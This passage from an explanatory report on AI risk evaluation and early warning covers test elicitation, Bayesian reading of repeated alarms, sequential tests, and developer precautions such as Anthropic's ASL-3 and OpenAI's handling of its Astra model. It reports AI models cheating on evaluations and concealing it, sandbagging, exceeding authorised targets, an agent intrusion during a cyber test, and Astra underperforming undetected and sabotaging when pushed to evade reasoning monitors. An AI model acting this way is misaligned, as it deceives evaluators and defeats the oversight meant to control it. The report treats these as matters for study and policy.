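3. Read the transcripts. METR searches for cheating with keywords and language models as well as by hand, and several people then review the suspicious runs. If the treatment of cheating changes the answer, publish every version, as METR did for Sol. Look for contamination too, meaning that the model saw the answers in training. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that researchers have documented it in widely used tests, and recommend keeping some questions under strict access controls. A model that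 does much better on published questions than on equally hard secret ones has probably seen the published ones.
4. Match the elicitation effort. If testers spend a month tuning the tools for a new model and an afternoon on the old one, part of the gap measures their own work. Had someone tested Sol with OpenAI's two settings and an equally able model without them, Sol would have seemed about three times as good.
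5. Try an independent set of tasks, ideally one that other people designed, so that the two sets are unlikely to share the same errors.
6. State what remains uncertain, including which results would change the conclusion.

In May 2026, evaluators might honestly have said that Mythos Preview was probably a real advance in cyberattacks, because it finished an exercise that no earlier model had finished and did better than the trend on separate tasks. They might have said it was unknown whether the model was also a jump in software work generally, because METR's tasks were too easy to tell. They could have added that longer tasks would help settle that question, and that exercises with active defenders would show how much the advance in cyberattacks matters in practice. A minister could act on that assessment more easily than on a figure of 16 hours.

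The most important step varies by case. For Sol, reading the transcripts was decisive, because the apparent leap to 270 hours depended on counting cheating as success. For Astra, the harness mattered most, and much of the gain remained when ARC Prize held the harness constant.

### Why a low score is weak reassurance

A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and could barely play the games. Within five months, it was clear that such models could do much better.

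Too small a token budget has the same effect. AISI says that results under its limit of 2.5 million tokens understate what models can do. In its network exercises it allowed 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A criminal group or a government could use more. An evaluator who reports that a model failed should therefore report the model's token budget and whether its score was still rising at the end.

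In the earlier example, an all-clear from a second, independent test cut the chance that a flagged model was dangerous from 8% to 1%, below the 2% threshold at which acting was worthwhile. Suppose poor elicitation means the second test catches only half of dangerous models instead of 90%, while still clearing 90% of harmless ones. An all-clear then lowers the chance only to about 5%, so the developer should still act.

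A model that recognises a test and has a reason to appear weak could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools or a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily reveal it. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. The cheating that METR saw shows a model treating the test as something to manipulate, but it was aimed at higher scores, so it isn't evidence of sandbagging.

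The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model can easily behave well for the length of a test. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the resemblance to a famous incident. Repeating the evaluation with tasks that look nothing like that incident would help show which explanation is right. Evaluators can also measure how often their methods uncover an ability that someone has planted in a model and trained it to hide.

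METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable for a model whose training may have taught it to evade monitoring, but it leaves a developer with no test score that would reassure METR. To address this, METR says outside evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether training has made models more honest or only harder to catch.

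## What should we believe after many signals and no catastrophe?

If an indicator of danger has fired five times and no harm has followed, some people will conclude that the indicator is worthless, and others that the harm is overdue. Bayes' rule, used earlier to interpret a single alarm, also applies to several alarms with no harm afterward.

Suppose harm follows a valid indicator's warning 20% of the time and a worthless one's 1% of the time, because harm sometimes happens anyway. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) Someone starts with even odds that the indicator is valid. A warning has an 80% chance of passing without harm if the indicator is valid and a 99% chance if it is worthless, so each warning without harm cuts the odds that it is valid by about a fifth. After five independent warnings without harm, the probability that the indicator is valid has fallen from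 50% to about 26%.

Firings without harm should therefore lower concern, but slowly, because even a valid indicator is followed by no harm four times in five. The expected risk of harm at the next firing falls from 10.5% to about 6%, which is still above the 2% threshold for action in the earlier example. It would take 14 firings without harm to bring the risk below 2%. A single case of harm would multiply the odds that the indicator is valid by 20, enough to cancel about 14 firings without harm.

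### When silence is weak evidence

The 26% figure assumes that the five signals were independent. If five people reported the same signal, then only one signal has passed without a catastrophe, and the probability falls only to about 45%.

Real cases often lie in between. Of Google DeepMind's five known cyber alerts, two were for versions of Gemini 2.5 and two were for Gemini 3 and its update, Gemini 3.1. If closely related models stay below the critical level for the same reasons, the five alerts amount to roughly three independent observations. Using the percentages above, three such observations would leave the probability at about 35%.

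The absence of harm is also weak evidence against an indicator if someone was preventing the harm. If safeguards stop 90% of harm whether or not the indicator is valid, harm might follow a valid indicator 2% of the time and a worthless one 0.1% of the time. Five signals without harm would then lower the probability that the indicator is valid only from 50% to 48%. A developer with strong safeguards can cite a lack of attacks as evidence that its release was safe, but this is only weak evidence that the model would be harmless without them.

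Harm may also take time to occur or be noticed. If only half of it would have become visible by now, the probability is about 38% after five signals with no visible harm.

### When each generation is more dangerous

The calculation so far assumes that the danger is the same at every alarm. But AI models change between alarms, so a harmless record for old models may be weak evidence about new ones. Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of harm at 1% for the first generation of models and doubles it with each later generation, while the other keeps it at 1%. The table starts with even odds between the two and shows the estimates just before each alarm, assuming no harm followed any earlier one.

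| Firing | Chance of harm if the danger grows | Probability that the danger grows | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Second | 2% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Third | 4% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 8% | 49% | 4.4% |
| Fifth | 16% | 47% | 8.1% |
| Sixth | 32% | 43% | 14% |

The absence of a catastrophe after five signals is slight evidence against the theory that the danger is growing, but the expected risk is about 14 times as high as at the start. Someone can therefore become less confident in that theory and still have good reason to worry more.

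This result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger doubles with each generation. If the danger rose by only one percentage point per generation, the growth hypothesis would have a probability of 47% after five signals without a catastrophe, and the expected risk at the sixth would be about 3%. The record so far barely helps us distinguish the two patterns of growth, because they differ most in generations that nobody has built yet. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially gave the doubling hypothesis a 10% chance would put the risk at the sixth signal at about 3% too.

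Evidence that the risk is growing therefore has to come from something other than the absence of harm. Tests run under comparable conditions can show that models are becoming more capable, but not that the risk of harm is doubling, because better safeguards could reduce the risk from each release even as the models improve.

### Beliefs that survive any silence

The doubling hypothesis makes predictions that could fail. If the signal fires a sixth time and nothing follows, the hypothesis's probability would fall from 43% to 34%, and a seventh such firing would lower it to 16%. Supporters could avoid this drop by claiming, each time nothing follows, that the doubling will begin with the next model. But each such claim is a new hypothesis, and it shouldn't be given the credibility that the failed one had.

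Other beliefs carry no such risk, such as the belief that a model is concealing its dangerous abilities until it can use them without being stopped. If this is true, there will certainly be no catastrophe for now, but that outcome is also 99% likely if the indicator is worthless. Seeing it five times would raise the belief's probability from 50% to only 51%. The belief may be true, but the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence for it.

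People who hold such a belief should say in advance what would count against it. If they believe a model is concealing abilities, evaluators can test their methods on other models with deliberately planted abilities. If the methods find nine in ten of those and then find nothing in the suspect model, someone who initially put the probability of concealment at 50% should lower it to about 9%. That assumes the methods detect real concealed abilities as well as planted ones, and a believer who doubts this should say so before seeing the result.

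Sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds. If they dismiss every incident as a badly run test, no incident could. The intrusions of summer 2026 could count as harm or as the absence of harm, so both sides should agree on a definition of harm before the next incident.

### Adding up weak signs

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but someone who judges each one separately may dismiss them all. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a way to combine signs as they arrive. Its sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the limits are about 18 and 0.11.

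Suppose existing models hide an error from their operator in 2% of test runs, and evaluators fear a new model does so in 10%. A run with a hidden error is five times as likely at the feared rate, so it multiplies the total by 5. A run without one multiplies it by about 0.92. The evaluators find hidden errors in the 8th, 15th and 21st runs. The total reaches 2.8 after the first, 8.3 after the second and 27 after the third, which passes the upper limit and raises an alarm. None of the three runs would have justified an alarm on its own. If there had been no hidden errors, the total would have fallen below the lower limit at the 27th run, and the evaluators could have stopped with an all-clear.

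In this example, Wald's test needs about 40 runs on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs would need 65 for the same error rates. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* likewise describes the saving in observations as considerable. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which 21 attempts at one oddly worded task would not be.

The tester also has to decide beforehand how large a change matters. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a tool that applied Wald's test to 23,020 admissions for heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts, with the same 5% and 10% error rates. The tool signalled when patients' odds of dying within 30 days were at least double what their condition would predict. It flagged six cases of high annual mortality across three hospitals, while the state's own reports identified five across two hospitals. In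 the AI example, the evaluators chose to distinguish hidden errors in 2% of runs from hidden errors in 10%, so the test is not designed to give a clear answer about a model that hides errors in 5%.

Wald's test adds up errors in the data as readily as real evidence. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that American researchers who monitor vaccine safety chose the test because they planned to check their data every week. When they tried it on two types of whooping-cough vaccine, the older type seemed to carry a lower risk of seizures, the opposite of what earlier studies had led them to expect. The raw data showed strong trends in recorded seizures over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Reports of AI incidents could similarly rise because more people are looking for them.

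### Watching for a change

Wald's test suits a question about one model, which either has the higher rate or doesn't. To detect a change that could begin at any time, statisticians use the cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The chart keeps a running total. Each new reading adds the amount by which the result exceeded expectations, minus a fixed allowance. If the total drops below zero, it resets to zero. If it rises above a set limit, the chart gives an alarm.

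In the run below, the readings are in standard deviations above or below the forecast. The allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5.

| Reading | Deviation from forecast | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | +1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | +1.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | +0.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 | +1.6 | 4.3 |
| 8 | +1.5 | 5.3 (alarm) |

No reading is two or more standard deviations above the forecast, so an evaluator who looked at each one separately might never have raised the alarm.

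The chart's return to zero is useful if danger may grow, because it keeps a long run of good results from hiding a new problem. In a plain running total, the new problem would have to cancel out years of good results before anyone noticed it.

With these settings, a chart that tracks both rises and falls gives a false alarm once every 465 readings on average, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. If results begin to run one standard deviation high, the chart takes about ten readings on average to detect the change. A developer that tests only its major releases could wait years for ten readings. The chart is better suited to weekly records of how people use a released model, which would provide ten readings in ten weeks.

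### Why some indicator usually fires

If a chart gives one false alarm in 465 readings, evaluators who keep 100 such charts on unrelated indicators will get a false alarm about once every five rounds of readings. Simpler tests give false alarms more often. If each of 20 unrelated indicators has a 5% chance of firing when nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one fires in a given round. An evaluator who reports that an indicator has fired should therefore also report how many others they checked.

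Checking a single indicator repeatedly causes a similar problem. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the chance that a trial of two equally good treatments will at some point seem to show a difference if researchers keep testing the growing data at the 5% level. The chance is 14% after five tests, 32% after 50, and 53% after 1,000. With no limit on the number of tests, a false result is certain. The chance rises more slowly than it does with unrelated indicators because each test reuses most of the data from the one before. Wald's limits already allow for checking after every observation, so the vaccine researchers could check weekly.

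One analysis of death rates produced mostly innocent signals, but one came from Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British public inquiry into events at a hospital, describes the analysis, which covered the patients of 1,009 family doctors. Twelve doctors crossed the threshold for a signal between 1993 and 1999. Eleven worked in areas with unusually many care homes for the elderly, which could explain the deaths, but the assessors could find no explanation for Shipman's signal.

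Eleven of those 12 alarms would count as false, yet investigating a dozen doctors to find Shipman would have been well worth the effort. The signal alone could not show that he was a murderer, only that someone should look more closely. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar use of data by regulators, who target their checks by risk in response to demands for less bureaucracy. An indicator used to select cases for inspection can acceptably be wrong far more often than one that triggers a penalty.

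Inspection still takes time, and reviewers can tire of it. One American system searched emergency calls for signs that someone had contaminated the water supply. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* reports that the system gave 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, about five a month, all caused by ordinary variation in calls. Many were statistically significant but involved so few cases that health officials had little interest in them. The officials also found the alarms too frequent, so the operators looked for an extra condition to filter them. The alarms show that the system was too sensitive to chance clusters of calls, but since no real contamination occurred, we can't tell whether the system would have detected it.

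A stricter threshold for each indicator would reduce false alarms but cause more misses. To bring the chance of any false alarm among 20 indicators down to about 5%, evaluators would have to set each one to fire falsely only 0.25% of the time. For a test as good as the one in the earlier example of AI releases, this would lower the detection rate from 82% to 40%.

Another remedy is to require several indicators to agree. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tested this on COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties. A naive rule gave 617 false alarms, about 1.7 for every outbreak. Two rules that each used a single Google search term gave 374 and 479, and a rule that combined several sources gave 110. But the combined rule also gave only 36 warnings that preceded some increase in cases, compared with 252 from the naive rule. For AI, requiring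 agreement makes most sense when each danger would affect several indicators. A model that had improved only at cyberattacks might set off only one indicator.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The absence of recorded incidents is ordinary evidence about most AI dangers, because people would survive to record a cyberattack or a failed attempt to make a virus. Extinction is different, because anyone who checks the record will find that it hasn't happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past a misleading guide to such risks. The title refers to the catastrophes that no one could find in their own history.

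Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 45 have an eruption that kills everyone, and 5 have an eruption that humanity survives. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so someone who relied on survivors' records would underestimate the 50% chance by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues argue that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that nobody could survive.

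Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this ignores the evidence from survival itself. Humanity is less likely to survive many periods if eruptions are common, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. He agrees that the record will tend to show too few eruptions in worlds known to have survived. But he argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide when the record is long enough.

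A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose that people find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Survival through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Given survival, finding one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, exactly the same ratio as if a coin had landed heads once in 11 throws.

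Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence of low risk. He argues that a human with the same facts should reach the same conclusion, because knowing "I am the human and not the Martian" has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on a view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute that view.

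In at least one case, the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence changes the estimate less than one might expect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tried to avoid the bias by using the Earth's late formation to estimate how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. According to Thomas, this method gives an average wait of at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, while counting survival as evidence gives at least 4.5 billion.

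Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural disasters and noted that the distant past generally provides little information about dangers people create. For extinction caused by AI, the short record matters more than who is right about the anthropic shadow. Even if the risk had been 10% a year, humanity would have had a 59% chance of surviving the past five years.

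## What should be done while the evidence is still ambiguous?

A developer whose tests suggest that a new model may be dangerous can wait for confirmation, apply safeguards as a precaution, respond in graded steps, or follow a rule it set in advance.

Waiting for a second test can make sense because most alarms are false and the test may cost little to run. In the earlier example, acting only when two independent tests agreed reduced total losses, not counting the second test and the delay. Waiting does little harm while the model stays inside the company, but may do much more if customers already have it. The company may also never get confirmation. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial on biological risks and says the results remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that insists on this kind of proof will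 therefore have it only for older models.

A precautionary developer applies the safeguards that the model would need if the danger were real. Under the cost-loss rule, this makes sense even if the danger is quite unlikely, provided the safeguards are cheap and the possible loss is large. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the think tank RAND, point out that people easily overlook the harms of precaution, which are diffuse and delayed. Rules can favour large companies over start-ups and block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that no one pursued. They still conclude that security policies should assume dangerous abilities may come early, because being unprepared would do much more harm than building test capacity too soon. That is a good argument for more testing, which is fairly cheap, but it doesn't settle whether to hold back a useful model for a year.

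Graded steps avoid a choice between full delay and doing nothing. Suppose that a full delay costs C and avoids a loss of 50C, as before, while extra monitoring costs a tenth as much and avoids half the loss. Monitoring is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above 0.4%. Delay is better than monitoring only if the chance is above 3.6%, because it costs an extra 0.9C and avoids a further 25C of loss. A model at the base rate of 1% therefore warrants extra monitoring but not a delay. If an alarm raises the chance to 8%, a delay is justified. If an independent all-clear then returns the chance to 1%, the delay should end and the monitoring should continue.

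A middle step can feel like enough when it isn't, as it did in October 1973, when Israel went on high alert without calling up its reserves.

An automatic rule is meant to prevent that kind of compromise. By the time an alarm goes off, the developer has spent heavily on the model, the launch date may be near, and the evidence is weak enough to explain away. The people who set the rule a year earlier were under less pressure.

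### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic scientific education. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation, had not come close. Because the test results differed between two new models, this warning was more informative than one triggered by every leading model.

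Anthropic began preparing before the alarm. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to build the stronger safeguards for its next leading model whether or not that model needed them, so that they would be ready and staff would have time to fix their faults. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold it. Because the model's files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed and would be easier to catch.

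The classifiers used a "moderate" amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions and later described the overall burden on the company as reasonable.

Anthropic said it might return to the lower level if it found Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later it still couldn't settle such questions. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and kept the safeguards.

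Applying safeguards before deciding whether a model had crossed the capability threshold protected the public with tolerable drawbacks, but it left that question unanswered. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company merely treated that way. Both get the same safeguards, but only the first is recorded as having crossed the threshold. If a developer never has to say whether a model crossed it, outsiders can't learn how often the developer's alarms are right. Anthropic says that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

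### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had also acted on suspicion before. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and treated it as "High" in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had announced stronger safeguards the month before, as its models approached the High level. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. By August it described its recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as having been assessed at the High level in cybersecurity, without calling this a precaution. These later assessments don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold.

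On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The evidence was a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

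OpenAI had already slowed its research after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for the latest models the company planned to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

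The evidence then became much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, declared Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate attack, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

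By OpenAI's account, the alarm proved correct within 25 days. The company could combine three of the four policies because the model was still in the laboratory. It sought confirmation while its precautions were in force and tightened them in steps. OpenAI lost time and computing because of the delay, but it took nothing away from existing customers.

OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, the highest level on its scale, but that level had changed how the company trained and released the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. In tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. It still complied with about one in twelve, so the company also relied on classifiers outside the model.

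These restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may get the chance to review a flagged action, but if a program uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task will stop. Defenders outside the first group also had to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

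OpenAI's safeguards include monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported on the day of release that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These results make the safeguards less reassuring, although the test conditions were artificial and Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. If monitoring is getting harder, any judgement that the safeguards are sufficient should have a fixed date for reassessment.

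### Automatic triggers

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) argues for "circuit breakers" that halt a release whenever a model fails any critical safety condition. Good results elsewhere couldn't make up for the failure, and no engineer could override the halt. The paper argues that developers in a race concentrate on speed and other things they can easily measure, and bypass voluntary rules when a deadline is near. It also cites the Hugging Face incident, which it attributes to exposed credentials and unverified copies of models. But according to the companies' disclosures, OpenAI's agents broke in during a cyber test, so the incident doesn't support the argument in the way the paper claims, though the point about deadlines doesn't depend on it.

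Sarma and colleagues advise caution about "trip wires" that would automatically set off a strategic response. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.) AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance when a model reaches them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

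The history cited against agreed triggers is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had agreed beforehand what governments would do when a model passed a bar examination, so the lack of a response doesn't show that an agreed trigger would fail. Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence, because the company had written down its thresholds and still couldn't tell whether its models had passed them.

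Sarma and colleagues still recommend some concrete triggers that make decision-makers reconsider their plans, for example when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks alone, or when they automate more than half of AI research. The trigger starts a review, and people then choose the response. The danger is that a review can go on for months while the model stays in use.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule avoids this by requiring people to justify continuing. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detection, so an agent might continue for about an hour before it is paused. At the average pace of the July intrusion, it would take about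 160 actions in that time.

This rule suits a pause in one training run, which does little harm and is easy to reverse. It would be a poor way to decide whether to withdraw a product that millions of people use. Starting bombers' engines in response to a NORAD alarm was similarly easy to reverse, unlike launching missiles. A trigger that requires a disruptive response also gives the people who run the tests a reason not to find that it has been met.

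### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This was the strongest kind of advance commitment, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A delay now depends on whether Anthropic thinks it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a TIME report.

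Anthropic gave three reasons: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels. It could have kept the pledge by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would defeat the purpose. It promised instead to publish safety goals and grade its progress towards them, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this is not a commitment, because every company has that freedom.

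The pledge had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards in time. But the company removed the pledge before it reached the levels at which keeping it would have been very expensive. It had also made smaller changes to the policy, which went through eight versions in 32 months (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, the company narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against. In another version, after missing a deadline by three days, it doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six. That change was defensible, since rushed tests can understate what a model can do.

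Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. One critic replied in a comment on the post that Anthropic employees had told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the revision as a question of trust.

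Karnofsky is right that a company shouldn't keep a harmful rule just because it once announced it. But a promise to pause was useful to outsiders because it let them predict what Anthropic would do when pausing looked unattractive. If the company decides each case on its merits, outsiders can rely only on its judgement. California's fines for breaking a published framework don't solve this, because a developer can change the framework first.

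OpenAI presented its pause of summer 2026 as a judgement about what the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra required, and mentioned no fixed pledge to stop. A pledge is therefore neither necessary for a pause nor enough to guarantee one. Advance commitments are likely to hold best when they require little sacrifice, or when competitors have to make the same sacrifice.

### Colour-coded terrorism alerts

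From March 2002 to April 2011, the United States publicly rated terrorism risk on a five-colour scale, from green for low to red for severe. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so people could learn from yellow only that officials had not raised the level to orange. An ordinary person also couldn't tell from a colour where an attack might come or what to do about it.

The alerts had no expiry date. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, the US government raised the level for aviation, and it stayed at orange until the system ended almost five years later. Officials have little reason to lower such a level, because people will blame them if an attack follows but rarely blame them for leaving it alone.

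The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has no colours. An alert describes a threat as "elevated" or "imminent", summarises what officials know, advises people what to do, and lapses on a stated date unless someone extends it. The new system corrected the old scale's faults but required threats to be so specific that the government had not issued a single alert by the end of 2015. The government then added "bulletins" for more general dangers and issued one after another as each expired. An expiry date forces someone to review a warning but doesn't ensure that they review it carefully.

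### What a warning should contain

A warning about an AI model should state how probable the danger is, what the evidence is, what the recipient should do, when the sender will review the warning, and what would lead them to withdraw it. The two developers' announcements only partly met this standard.

| Element | Anthropic on Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI on Astra, 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Could not rule out Critical |
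| Evidence | Comparison with an earlier model; outside testers' views | Internal tests, without scores; expert opinion |
| Action | The company's own safeguards | The company's own controls and pauses |
| Review | Further testing, no date | Further testing, no date |
| Cancellation | A finding that the model is below the threshold | Not stated |

"Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 80%. It is vague in the same way as the "slim chances" that Israel's chief of staff spoke of in 1973. A range such as 30% to 60% would show the uncertainty and still let people with different amounts to lose decide for themselves. The experiments described earlier also suggest that people leave their usual course more readily when they can see a probability.

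OpenAI missed an opportunity by not including advice on how to prepare in its first announcement, 27 days before Astra's release. A hospital network manager who read it would have learned that a powerful new tool for attackers and defenders might be coming, but not whether to install software updates faster, check the backups or do nothing.

In a better notice about a hypothetical model, the developer might estimate a 30% to 60% chance that the model has a Critical ability. The developer would report that the model built working attacks in 6 of 20 fresh tests, two of them with an expert's help, compared with 1 of 20 for its predecessor. It would ask operators of essential services to install security updates within two days, and would promise a new assessment by 1 October. It would withdraw the warning if an outside evaluator with good tools and a large computing budget found that the model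 could not attack any well-defended system unaided.

The review date should apply to the warning, but not automatically to the safeguards. If nobody finishes the review on time, the public warning could lapse while the safeguards stay in place until someone gives a reason to remove them.

### Who should sound the alarm

Developers usually see the evidence first. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen Astra's results in the first week of August. Sarma and colleagues also think the leading laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, though each may be reluctant to share its figures for fear of rivals and regulators.

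A developer's warning is more credible if the developer gives something up when making it. When OpenAI warned about Astra, it delayed training and restricted a product. Those actions are better evidence of sincerity than a press release that only describes a model as powerful. But a sincere developer's measurements can still be wrong, and developers can influence how their models are measured. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had done. Sarma and colleagues want sustained funding for evaluation outside the laboratories.

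Outside evaluators have weaker commercial motives, but they depend on developers for access. Governments can reach the public and compel a response, but they may play down a danger for political reasons. Since each source has a weakness, no single body should control the assessment the way Israel's military intelligence did in 1973. A developer could immediately send its raw results to at least two outside evaluators, each of which would give its own probability of a dangerous jump. A government agency would then turn the findings into advice for the public and would have to report any serious disagreement along with its conclusion.

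Staff need another way to raise a warning in case their managers hold it back. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and let employees make informal inquiries. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. These are useful safeguards against warnings being withheld inside one company, but they don't provide information directly to a government.

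### Planning around a warning shot

Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that nobody should rely on a "warning shot", a harmful but limited AI disaster, to settle the debate and make strict measures politically possible. Some people expect that it will, and events do sometimes change what governments will accept. A visible disaster is also easier to understand than a test score.

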